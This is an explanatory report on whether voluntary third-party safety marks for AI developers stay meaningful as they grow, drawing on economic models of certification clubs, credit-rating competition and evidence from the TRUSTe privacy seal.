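# Third-party safety marks for AI developers: do voluntary certifications keep their meaning as membership grows?

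## What a safety mark tells a buyer, and who issues one

A safety mark is a badge, certificate or seal that a company may display after an outside body has checked the company, or something it makes, against a set of safety requirements. Some marks are compulsory, such as the CE mark on many products sold in the European Union. Companies apply for voluntary marks because customers, insurers or governments may prefer a supplier that holds one. An early example dates from 1894, when the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of American insurers, set up a bureau that tested electrical fittings and devices for a fee and reported on their safety. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how the bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories, gave makers of good fittings a way to distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. Voluntary marks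 have since spread to energy use, environmental management and online privacy, and in the 2020s to companies that build AI.

As more companies carry a mark, it becomes better known and earns more fees for the people who run it. But the mark is informative to buyers only while unsafe companies find it hard to get. Voluntary marks in many industries have faced this conflict between adding members and staying strict, and marks for AI developers face it too.

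### Why anyone relies on a mark

Buyers can judge some qualities before paying, such as the colour of a coat, and others only after use, such as the taste of a meal. Economists call a product or service a credence good if it has qualities that buyers cannot judge even after use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this category to the other two. Car repair is the standard example, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the subject, opens with it. The owner can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part or whether the mechanic fitted one.

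Safety practices are hidden in much the same way. A careful factory and a careless one may each ship a thousand units without an accident, in which case their customers can't tell them apart from experience. Dranove and Jin find gaps in the other things a buyer might rely on. Experience helps little when people buy rarely or cannot trace a failure to its cause, such as whether brakes wore out early because of a defect or the driver. Warranties usually cover outright failure rather than degrees of quality, and are rare for professional services. A brand depends on the seller's own marketing. A certifier has expertise that the buyer lacks and can pool the experience of many customers.

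*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) further distinguishes between credence and Potemkin qualities in AI. Whether a system is biased is a credence quality, which outsiders can determine only by observing the system many times or at great cost. Whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before release is a Potemkin quality, which outsiders cannot determine without inside information.

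Much of what matters about an AI developer's safety is hidden from outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer does give outsiders more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper argues that full openness would not solve this, because some of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Studying only the released model is not enough either, since risk also depends on how a company protects its systems from theft, how it uses models internally before release, and who decides that a model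 is safe enough. Even accurate findings may become misleading within days or weeks.

### The chain behind a mark

People often confuse the bodies that stand between the company and the buyer. The scheme owner writes the standard and owns the mark. It need not operate the scheme itself, and it can be a government authority, a trade association or a certifier, according to *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary published by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The certifier checks an applicant against the standard and grants or refuses the mark. ISO/IEC count this as certification only if the certifier is a third party, independent of the applicant and with no interest as a user of the product. A customer's audit of its own supplier therefore doesn't count, and neither does an audit by an outside consultant whom the applicant controls.

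The accreditor checks whether certifiers are competent, impartial and consistent. It is usually a national body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or the Standards Council of Canada. Accreditors evaluate one another against a common standard, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, and since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has overseen the system worldwide. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, advises companies that accreditation is not compulsory for certifiers and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO only writes standards. It certifies nobody and lets no one use its logo in connection with certification, so the phrase "ISO certified" on a company's website does not name the body whose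 judgement the buyer is relying on.

This report calls a company that holds the mark a member. (ISO/IEC reserve that word for those who help to write a scheme's rules, and call a company that only works under them a participant.) The last group is the audience, meaning the buyers, investors, insurers and regulators who see the mark. The mark's success depends heavily on them, because it will not discipline companies if losing it has no consequences. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, acknowledges that a label changes little unless this audience treats it as relevant to its decisions.

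The company being checked usually pays the body that checks it. Dranove and Jin note how common this applicant-pays model is where sellers choose whether to seek certification. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, a study of privacy and safety seals on websites, Edelman (2009) explains that a certifier that raises its demands discourages renewals and new applications, and so cuts its own income. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms for AI audits that would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

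### Product, management system, company

A certificate can cover a product or a company's way of working. A product certificate means that samples of, for instance, a model of kettle passed a set of tests. A management-system certificate means that an auditor found the company using procedures for setting objectives, assessing risks and correcting faults. ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI are standards of this second type. A company can hold a management-system certificate and still make a bad product if it follows its procedures but sets poor goals.

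Certifiers follow separate rules for management systems and products. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) reports that people often mistake a management-system certificate for a product certificate. The expert group behind the report, which the University of Toronto institute convened with two partners, would like to see the two kinds of certification joined for AI because neither fits well on its own. Product certification suits an object that stays the same after the test, but AI systems change gradually from version to version, give probabilistic answers, and often contain opaque components from other suppliers. Early management-system standards for AI deliberately left open what "responsible" development means.

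Certifying a whole company would mean assessing whether the organisation, taken together, is safe. Brundage and colleagues recommend this approach for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but it is also the hardest to check. Every certificate has a scope, the part of the company or the range of products that it covers. A company may hold a valid certificate for one business unit and print the badge on every page of its website, and a hurried buyer may wrongly assume that the whole company is certified.

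### When a mark carries information

Call a developer sound if its safety practices are what the mark is supposed to vouch for. A buyer starts with some estimate of the chance that a given developer is sound, then sees the mark. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

P(sound | mark) = P(mark | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(mark | sound) × P(sound) + P(mark | unsound) × P(unsound)]

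Here P(mark | sound) is the share of sound developers that hold the mark, and P(mark | unsound) the share of unsound ones that do. The bracket is the share of all developers that hold it, an average of those two rates weighted by how common each sort of developer is. Edelman asks when the mark should raise the buyer's estimate at all, that is, when P(sound | mark) exceeds P(sound). Dividing both sides by P(sound) shows that this happens when P(mark | sound) exceeds the average in the bracket, and a rate can beat an average of itself and one other rate only by beating that other rate. So the condition comes down to

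P(mark | sound) > P(mark | unsound)

A mark is informative only if sound companies get it at a higher rate than unsound ones. Edelman shows that this is equivalent to holders of the mark being sound more often than non-holders, which is easier to check in practice.

That is a low bar, and a mark can clear it by a hair. A mark keeps its meaning, in the sense that matters to a buyer, if the gap between the two rates stays wide as the scheme grows. Take 100 developers, of which 60 are sound and 40 are not. With no mark to go by, a buyer who picks one at random has a 60% chance of a sound one. Now suppose three different schemes (the numbers are invented):

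| Scheme | Sound developers certified | Unsound developers certified | Chance that a holder is sound | Sound developers among non-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 1 | 95% | 40 of 79 (51%) |
| Large and loose | 55 | 25 | 69% | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Large and strict | 55 | 1 | 98% | 5 of 44 (11%) |

The mark loses most of its value as a recommendation when the small scheme is replaced by the large, loose one. The probability that a holder is sound is then 69%, not far above the 60% that the buyer began with. This is dilution, a fall in how much an observer can learn from the mark about its holders. Size alone does not cause it. The large, strict scheme has nearly three times as many members as the small one, and its mark is slightly more reliable, because it admits one unsound developer along with 55 sound ones, while the small scheme admits one along with 20.

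The last column shows that a missing mark is more informative in the large, loose scheme. In the small scheme, 40 of the 79 non-holders are sound, and most of them perhaps never applied, so lacking the mark means little. In the large scheme, only 5 of the 20 non-holders are sound, so lacking the mark is a real warning, even though holding it has become weak evidence of soundness. This is consistent with the model in *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017), in which certification at the seller's initiative is informative even when the seller does not use it.

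Whether that justifies the loose scheme depends on which mistake does more harm. A buyer who deals only with mark holders passes over 40 sound developers and trusts 1 unsound one under the small scheme, but passes over 5 and trusts 25 under the loose one. The small scheme is the better filter if trusting an unsound developer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as passing over a sound one. The ratio may well be lower than that for a spelling checker, but it is surely far higher for a frontier model, whose failures can hurt people who never bought it.

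The percentages also depend on the assumption that 60 of the 100 developers are sound. If only 20 were sound, a loose scheme with the same two rates would leave a holder with a 27% chance of being sound. So if a scheme's members get worse, the cause may be a change in the industry rather than in the scheme, and an observer who sees only the members cannot tell which.

### Three ways to grow

A scheme's inclusiveness is the share of eligible companies it admits. Its strictness depends on how demanding its standard is and how likely it is that someone catches and punishes a breach, at worst by expulsion, which means withdrawing the mark. A scheme can become more inclusive in three ways, and a count of members does not distinguish them.

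Membership may grow while the standard stays the same. Some new members were already sound and now find the mark worth the trouble; others improve in order to qualify, as a scheme's founders usually hope. In the example, this is the move from the small scheme to the large, strict one. Cihon and colleagues point out that a scheme can accidentally limit this growth if its assessment is so burdensome that sound companies stay away. Economists' "club" models of certification address how far a strict scheme can grow before its demands put off new members.

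The scheme owner may instead lower the standard. Every certificate may still be accurate, because each member meets the criteria, but the criteria no longer distinguish sound companies from the rest. Anyone who compares two editions of the rulebook can see this change. The standard can also fall in effect without a new edition, because AI moves fast and requirements that were demanding two years ago may now be routine for any competent developer.

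Alternatively, the standard can stay the same while the checking becomes less thorough. The certifier takes on more applicants than its staff can examine, accepts companies' own documents instead of gathering evidence itself, or stops following up complaints. Some certificates are then false. Cihon and colleagues call this symbol-substance decoupling, meaning that the badge no longer reflects the practice it is supposed to certify, and they name continuous assessment by qualified, independent assessors as a main protection. Outsiders have trouble detecting the problem because the published rules look as strict as before. They can look for signs of it in other places, such as the number of audits per member, the number of expulsions, and who found the known violations.

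Both looser routes invite adverse selection, the tendency of less trustworthy companies to seek a mark that is easy to get. Edelman gives two reasons why such a scheme might last even when some buyers notice. Some buyers learn slowly and judge today's members by the quality of earlier ones, so later, dubious members benefit from the reputation of the first. Others never learn, and if there are enough of them the mark stays profitable. A scheme may therefore still be growing, making money and widely displayed years after its mark stopped meaning anything.

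The same question therefore applies to theoretical models, membership lists, experiments and case histories. As the scheme grew, did sound companies keep getting the mark at a much higher rate than unsound ones? If not, the next question is whether the standard, the checking or the mix of applicants had changed.

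## Economic models of how large a strict scheme can grow

A company that joins a safety scheme bears the cost of safer practice and gets a mark for which buyers may pay extra. It could also take the mark and skip the safer practice. Economists have modelled when complying is more profitable than cheating, and the answer depends partly on how many other companies hold the mark. The fullest model, in *Green Clubs* (Van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010), concerns environmental labels such as Energy Star, the American government's mark for energy-efficient products. It treats such a scheme as a club, which in economics is a group whose members share a benefit that they can deny to outsiders. Here the benefit is the mark's reputation. The same algebra applies to a safety mark.

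### Entry until the gain is gone

All companies in the model are alike, and each sells one unit of a product to one buyer. The scheme's standard is θ (theta), the amount of care that each member must take. Buyers cannot observe care and do not believe uncertified claims, so a company without the mark takes no extra care. Buyers will pay a premium of f(θ) for a marked product. The premium rises with the standard, but by less and less. Each member spends αθ on care and pays a fee c(n), an equal share of the cost of running a scheme with n members.

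At first each newcomer lowers everyone's fee, because more members share the cost of writing the standard and advertising the mark. Beyond some size, each newcomer raises it. Van 't Veld and Kotchen mention longer negotiations, members whose different technologies all need their own checks, and a limited supply of good outside certifiers as possible reasons. They also show that the results are the same if the crowding comes from buyers, who may value a mark less once everybody has it.

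A company joins as long as the premium exceeds the cost of care plus the fee. If anyone who meets the standard may enter, companies keep joining until

f(θ) − αθ − c(n) = 0

In an invented example, buyers pay a premium of f(θ) = 10√θ for a standard θ, the extra care costs αθ with α = 1, and each member's fee is c(n) = 100/n + n/10 when there are n members. At a standard of 25, the premium is 50 and the extra care costs 25, which leaves 25 for the fee. The fee is 11 with 10 members, falls to about 6 with 32, and rises back to 11 with 100. It reaches 25 at about 246 members, where entry stops because members no longer gain anything from belonging.

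### When honesty pays

That calculation assumes that the certifier catches every breach. Suppose instead that it catches a cheating member with probability q in any one period, say a year, and that the scheme then expels the member for good. Checking costs each member mq per period. An honest member's gain per period is then

R = f(θ) − αθ − c(n) − mq

Economists call this kind of gain a rent, meaning income above what the company needs to break even. A member also discounts the future, valuing money that arrives next period at a fraction δ of money now. An honest member expects R every period, forever, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today.

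A member that cheats for one period saves the whole cost of care, αθ, if the certifier misses it. If the certifier catches it, it loses the mark and all the future rent. Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected saving:

q × R/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − q) × αθ

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/q and writing R out in full gives the model's no-cheating condition:

f(θ) − αθ − c(n) − mq ≥ [(1 − δ)(1 − q)/q] αθ

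When detection is certain (q = 1), the right-hand side is zero and the condition allows the same membership as open entry did. When it is less than certain, members must earn some rent to stay honest. A larger scheme has higher fees and so lower rents, so the condition limits honest membership. The table shows that limit for the same invented numbers, with δ = 0.9 and free checking (m = 0).

| Standard θ | Certain detection | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 |
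|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 205 | 196 | 168 | 121 |
| 16 | 236 | 219 | 170 | 84 |
| 25 | 246 | 220 | 143 | none |
| 36 | 236 | 199 | 84 | none |

If the certifier catches every cheat, raising the standard from 9 to 25 increases membership from 205 to 246, because the premium grows by more than the cost of care. If it catches only one cheat in five, the same change reduces honest membership from 168 to 143, because a higher standard gives every member more to save by cheating and weak checks do little to offset that. Within this range, a stricter standard reduces membership only when the checking is weak. Above 25, it does so however good the checking is, because the extra premium no longer covers the cost of the extra care.

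To raise the standard from 9 to 25 and keep all 168 members honest, the certifier would have to increase its chance of catching a cheat from 20% to about 25%. This would cost little if checks are cheap.

The condition also implies that growth can make cheating worthwhile even when the standard and the thoroughness of inspections stay the same. Suppose a scheme has a standard of 25, a 20% chance of detection and 143 members. Each member earns a rent of 10 per period, worth 100 over time, so cheating has an expected cost of 20, equal to its expected saving. If twenty more companies join, the fee rises by about 2, the rent falls to about 8, and cheating becomes the better choice for all 163 members, including those that had been honest for years.

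Van 't Veld and Kotchen hold q fixed as the scheme grows, but in practice it would probably fall, because a certifier with a fixed staff checks a smaller share of a longer list. If the staff in the example can examine 50 members per period and catch every cheat among them, the scheme's maximum size at a standard of 25 is about 180 members instead of 246.

The cost of checking also limits how many honest members a scheme can support. If a check that is certain to catch a cheat costs each member 10 per period, the scheme can support only 143 honest members, because the checks use up so much of the premium. A 50% chance of detection costs 5 per member and supports 169, the most that any detection rate can support in this example. At 20%, the number drops to 122. A scheme owner who wants as many honest members as possible may therefore sensibly choose imperfect checks. How far this applies depends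 on the product. Van 't Veld and Kotchen contrast low-flow toilets, whose design an inspector can verify once at launch, with shade-grown coffee or sustainably cut timber, which require repeated visits to the places of production.

The model simplifies cheating by assuming that the chance of detection does not depend on how far a member falls short, so a member that cheats at all takes no care. Real members may meet most of the standard but not all of it, and small shortfalls are presumably harder to detect.

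### Whether buyers see expulsions

A scheme that admits every applicant has no obvious way to stop growing at the largest size where its mark is still reliable. In the model, whether it stops there anyway depends on whether buyers learn of expulsions.

Suppose buyers learn of expulsions immediately. When a scheme has reached the largest size at which its members stay honest, an outside company knows that one more member would lead everyone to cheat, that expulsions would follow, and that buyers would then abandon the mark. The company would never earn back the cost of certification, so it stays out. The scheme therefore stays at that size without turning anyone away.

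If buyers don't see expulsions, nothing deters an outsider from joining and cheating. With the invented numbers, a cheating member collects 50 and spends nothing on care, so companies keep joining until the fee reaches 50, at about 498 members. At that point no member meets the standard. Buyers as rational as economists assume would foresee this and refuse to pay for the mark of any open scheme with imperfect checks. Real buyers may be slower to catch on, as Edelman argued about website seals such as TRUSTe's privacy mark.

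Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that industry associations and governments that run schemes both gain from publicising enforcement. Many scheme owners don't behave this way, because an expulsion looks embarrassing and they are tempted to let a bad member's certificate lapse quietly. In the model, doing so removes the only thing that keeps an open scheme from taking in too many members.

### Who runs the scheme

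Companies that join a scheme ignore two effects on other people. They raise the fees of existing members, which tends to make an open scheme too large. They also benefit people who buy nothing from them, for example through cleaner air, and because buyers do not pay for those benefits, the scheme tends to be too small. Whether open entry produces too many members or too few depends on which effect is larger, and scheme owners differ in which effect they care about. The table applies the owners' aims to the same invented numbers, assuming that detection is certain.

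| Scheme owner | Aim | Standard | Members | Total care (θ × n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association that can cap entry | Highest profit per member | 25 | 32 | about 790 |
| Government that can charge an entry fee, where only buyers benefit | Largest combined gain to buyers and members | 25 | 125 | about 3,100 |
| Campaign group | Most care in total | 55 | 186 | about 10,200 |

An industry association stops growing at the size where fees are lowest, since another member would reduce existing members' profits. Competition law may forbid it to turn away qualified companies. If it has to admit everyone, profits vanish and it has no reason to found a scheme, so van 't Veld and Kotchen think a government might waive the competition rules for some industry schemes. When buyers see expulsions, an association can also limit its membership by deliberately checking badly. In the example, catching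 only about 12% of cheats leaves room for only 32 honest members, each of whom earns enough to stay honest.

A low inspection rate therefore does not by itself show that a mark is meaningless, because a small scheme with rich members can keep them honest with few checks, while a crowded one needs many.

The campaign group sets the highest standard in the table and accepts fewer members than open entry at 25 would bring, because it counts only the total amount of care. A government that cannot charge or subsidise members chooses the same scheme, as long as people other than the buyers benefit at all. Open entry eliminates the members' gains, leaving only the public benefit to maximise. Where the public benefit is very large, even the campaign group's scheme is too small and too lax, and the best policy is to pay companies to join.

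The idea of treating environmental schemes as clubs came from political science. Van 't Veld and Kotchen credit it to Aseem Prakash, who later developed it with Matthew Potoski, though not as a formal economic model. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski describe members as earning goodwill that outsiders cannot share. Members earn it only if regulators, suppliers and customers believe that the rules lead to good results, and it lasts only if something stops members from shirking. To prevent shirking, they list outside audits, compulsory disclosure of the findings, and penalties for members who fall short. Most of this matches the no-cheating condition, with goodwill as f(θ) and audits and penalties making q matter.

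Unlike a model with identical companies, their account considers which kinds of firm join. They studied the environmental standard ISO 14001, which nearly 50,000 facilities in 118 countries had joined when they wrote. It appealed more to firms with middling environmental records than to leaders or laggards. That is good for inclusiveness, since middling firms are usually the most numerous. But it makes a missing mark harder to interpret, because if the best performers stay away, a firm without the mark may be among the best or the worst.

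### Certifiers that live on fees

The models so far assume that the certifier does its job faithfully and that only members are tempted to cheat. But a certifier usually earns its money from the companies it checks, and it may choose what to tell the public. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns each applicant's quality and decides in advance how much to reveal. Lizzeri shows that, in a class of such markets, a certifier without rivals does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still keep a large part of the value the market creates.

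In a simple invented example, a certifier earns more the less demanding its badge is. Companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and companies have no other way to prove their quality. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a company applies only if its score raises its price by more than the fee. The certifier's best fee is 25, which the half of companies scoring above 50 pay, so its income averages 12.5 per company in the industry. If it instead offers a pass/fail badge to every company above 40, holders average 70 and the rest average 20. The badge is therefore worth 50, and 60% of companies pay for it, so income averages 30. If any company can get the badge, buyers assume that a company without one is the worst in the industry, so every company pays 50 and income averages 50.

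In *Coarse Grades*, Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen argue that a pass-or-fail mark can be the better design even for a certifier that wants to inform the public and has no interest in profit. Companies of middling quality will apply for a simple pass, but they would not volunteer for an exact score that showed how middling they were. Harbaugh and Rasmusen contrast Energy Star, a voluntary mark that tells shoppers only that a product passed, with the EnergyGuide label, which American law requires on large appliances and which gives exact figures. Underwriters Laboratories also awards a pass or a fail, and typically keeps its detailed test results confidential.

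Marks also affect how much care companies take. In the model in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), a certifier raises quality because buyers become better informed, but quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This result assumes that certifiers publish a disclosure rule and stick to it. If a certifier can adjust its verdict after seeing the applicant, competition may instead lead it to reveal less.

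### Shopping for a verdict

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies how the sponsor of a product or proposed technical standard chooses among competing certifiers. The certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor and how much they care about users. The sponsor would like the friendliest certifier, but users discount approval from one that approves everything. So the sponsor picks the friendliest certifier that users will still believe, and a sponsor with a weak product has to go to a stricter one.

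On this view, shopping for a certifier is fairly harmless because users' scepticism limits it. In their working paper *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices where a proposed standard is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm where the standard is attractive. They also find that a sponsor with few certifiers to choose from has to concede more to users than it would like.

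Scepticism fails when buyers cannot see where else a developer has applied. In the earlier example of 100 developers, 60 sound and 40 unsound, a certifier that judges each correctly four times out of five passes 48 sound developers and 8 unsound ones, so a holder has an 86% chance of being sound. If there is a second, equally good certifier, and developers who fail at one can try the other without telling buyers, about 58 sound developers and 14 unsound ones end up with at least one pass, and the chance falls to 80%. With five certifiers it is 69%, the same as for the large and loose scheme, even though each certifier is as competent and honest as before. If buyers could see both verdicts of two certifiers, a developer with two passes would have a 96% chance of being sound.

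*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this problem for credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating. In the model, an agency sets its fee, studies whether an investment is good or bad, and receives a signal that is right more often than not. It then proposes a rating, which the borrower can buy and publish or decline. Some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest. Others, such as fund managers whose pay hardly depends on the outcome, take the rating at face value. An agency loses reputation if it praises an investment that then defaults.

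Over a wide range of assumptions, the market works better with one rating agency than with two. Two agencies could give investors more information, but they also give the borrower more chances to get a flattering rating and buy only that one. When Bolton and colleagues extend the model to two periods, so that the value of reputation comes from future business, the market always works better with one agency. They cite Roland Strausz's argument that honest certification resembles a natural monopoly. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings in boom years, when there are many trusting investors and few failures, and for borrowers who bring them a lot of business.

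Their proposed solution has three parts. First, the borrower would pay before learning its rating, so the agency would gain nothing by inflating it. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, obtained an agreement of this kind from the three large agencies, and researchers in Gujarat, India, ran an experiment that tested a related change in how environmental auditors are paid. Second, every rating a borrower requests would be public, because a borrower that pays in advance could still hide a bad one. Third, someone would oversee the agency's methods, because an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into its analysis.

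### What happened when Fitch grew

Credit ratings also offer a rare chance to test such ideas with data, because a rating is an estimate of how likely a company is to default and can be checked against later defaults. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Their smaller rival Fitch then expanded, partly through mergers, and its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to test whether Moody's and S&P rated companies differently in industries where Fitch had a larger share.

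The study found that ratings became higher and less informative as Fitch's share of an industry grew. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (about 14 percentage points) went with a one-step rise, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. With controls for each firm's characteristics, the figure was about one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. Firms with heavy debts, which care most about their ratings, benefited most. The link between ratings and bond yields was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch was strong (the 75th percentile of its share) than in those where it was weak (the 25th percentile).

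Investment grade is the upper part of the rating scale, and many funds may buy nothing below it, so it works much like a pass mark. Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch was a weak competitor, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms. Where Fitch was strong, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from one specification, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the rating clearly separated the two groups much less well where Fitch was strong.

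Ratings shopping cannot easily explain the change. Moody's and S&P rate practically all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company could add a Fitch rating but couldn't get rid of the other two. Becker and Milbourn think the cause is lower future profit. An agency stays accurate to protect later business, and a strong rival makes that business worth less. This is the no-cheating condition applied to the certifier. Members of a crowded scheme stop taking care when their rents are too small to be worth protecting, and certifiers in a crowded market seem to do the same.

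Whether Fitch's growth caused the inflation is still in dispute. The main alternative explanation is that Fitch grew where something else was already pushing ratings up. Against this, Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and the demand for credit in an industry. They also point out that the bonds Fitch itself rated tended to have lower grades from the older agencies, whereas across industries those agencies' grades were higher where Fitch's share was larger. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argue that hidden features of industries affected both Fitch's share and the ratings. Once they allowed for this, the relation between the two disappeared.

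Evidence from other kinds of rating is also mixed. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) examines complex securities after the financial crisis, when the older agencies' reputations were very poor. New agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones, and there is suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share. By contrast, *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, describes a stricter newcomer. When S&P began rating insurers, which only A.M. Best had done before, it used a different scale with stricter requirements and attracted insurers that were better than average for their Best grade.

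When Fitch entered the market, it tended to get bonds that the older agencies had marked down, whereas S&P, when it entered insurance, attracted companies that wanted to stand out from others with the same grade. A second certifier can make marks more informative if its customers feel underrated and its standard is demanding enough to show that they are. A new certifier that depends on customers others have rejected will probably make marks less informative.

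### A market with a handful of developers

These economic models describe markets with many similar companies and, in most of the models, no shortage of people who can check them. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, they differ enormously in size, and few outside groups have the skills to evaluate their work.

So a scheme for frontier developers may have too few members to cover its costs long before it has too many to keep them honest. In the invented example, a scheme with a standard of 25 would need five members to cover its fixed costs, even if cheating were always detected. With a 20% chance of detection, it would need seven to keep honesty worthwhile. If a scheme with five members expelled one, the other four could not cover the fixed costs. Everyone involved would know that, so the threat of expulsion would carry little weight. Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that the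 scheme owner can bind itself to expel cheats, but they acknowledge that an owner may prefer to renegotiate once it has caught one. They suggest handing enforcement to an outside auditor, which helps only if somebody else would cover the lost fees.

Scarce evaluators lower the maximum size of an honest scheme, because the cost per member starts climbing early. If each additional member in the example raised the average fee by 1 instead of 0.1, a scheme with certain detection could hold at most 20 members. With a 50% chance of detection, it could hold 16. With a 20% chance, no scheme of any size would be honest, so even a small scheme could no longer rely on light checks.

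Two terms in the no-cheating condition also look unfavourable for AI. Much of a developer's safety lies in how it trains, tests and guards its models, so checking it is more like visiting a coffee farm repeatedly than inspecting a toilet once. And a developer that believes the market will be won or lost within a few years will care less about what a mark might earn later. With a 50% chance of detection and a standard of 25, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the largest membership without cheating from 220 to 116. That limit is irrelevant to an industry of ten companies, but each company would need five times as much rent to stay honest.

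The model's condition that buyers see expulsions is much easier to meet in an AI scheme with ten famous members than in a scheme with thousands of obscure ones. The expulsion of a leading AI developer would be in the news the same day, whereas an organic-food scheme could expel a farm without many shoppers noticing.

The premium is probably the weakest part of the analogy. In Van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, buyers pay for benefits that they enjoy themselves, such as better health or a good conscience. If the worst harms from frontier AI would mostly hit people who never chose the product, buyers have little reason to pay for preventing them, and the model would imply that joining should be subsidized. The model also adds up care across members. Safety from a catastrophic accident might depend more on the least careful developer than on the sum, in which case a strict scheme that left out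 one reckless company would have achieved less than its total suggests. The mark may also be worth little to a market leader whom customers already trust, much as the environmental leaders were lukewarm about ISO 14001.

AI auditors resemble credit rating agencies closely enough that some critics expect them to repeat the agencies' failure. Bolton and colleagues' result about valuable customers applies especially strongly to AI evaluators, because one with five clients of equal size risks a fifth of its income with every unwelcome verdict. If one client is much larger than the others, an unwelcome verdict on that client risks far more. Leniency could also go undiscovered for a long time, as it can with bonds, many of which get their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature. Becker and Milbourn could still measure the decline in rating quality because they had more than 18,000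 yearly records of rated firms, about 1% of which were followed by a default within three years. There will be far fewer frontier developers to study, and hopefully far fewer failures.

Ratings also had a protection that AI marks lack. Moody's and S&P could use published accounts to rate a company that refused to pay, although they considered private information only for companies that did pay. If an AI developer turns an evaluator away, the evaluator can test little beyond the released model. The scarcity of evaluators may limit shopping for a favorable verdict, since a developer unhappy with one evaluator has few others to try. But a developer could still commission several evaluations and publish only the most favorable, and only a rule requiring every commissioned evaluation to be made public would prevent that.

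## TRUSTe's membership record, 1998 to 2006

Few voluntary marks can be checked the way Becker and Milbourn checked credit ratings against later defaults, because usually nobody tests members and non-members in the same way. TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, is an exception. The Internet Archive kept dated copies of its member list, and the company SiteAdvisor ran the same automated tests on a very large number of sites, with and without the seal. Edelman matched the member lists to the test results, which gives probably the most direct record of a mark's quality while its membership grew.

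TRUSTe started in 1997 as a Californian non-profit that both wrote the rules and checked applicants. Its founders and sponsors included Microsoft, Intel, America Online (AOL) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Edelman thinks the companies wanted private certification as an alternative to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. In 1999 the FTC cited seal programs as a reason the country did not yet need new privacy laws. It changed its position the following spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Web Privacy Programs Are Scrutinized* (2000).

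TRUSTe's standard for members was low. *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008) describes how TRUSTe first planned three icons, for good, acceptable and bad privacy policies. No site wanted to display the bad one, so TRUSTe replaced them with a single badge, which at first meant little more than that the site had a privacy policy. Its chief executive later said that TRUSTe would not attract companies if it required them to get every user's consent for any use of personal data.

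### Half a million sites

SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman used the results to classify about half a million sites, the most visited according to a large American internet provider, as trustworthy or untrustworthy.

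Of these sites, 924 held the TRUSTe seal, and 50 of them (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 others. A random group of 924 uncertified sites would contain about 23 untrustworthy ones, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held the seal, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so it also fails the basic condition for an informative mark, which is to be more common among trustworthy sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

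Members might differ from other sites in ways unrelated to TRUSTe, so Edelman ran probit regressions, which estimate how several factors together affect a probability. After controlling for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org, he found that a site with a 2.5% chance of being untrustworthy without the seal had about a 4.6% chance with it.

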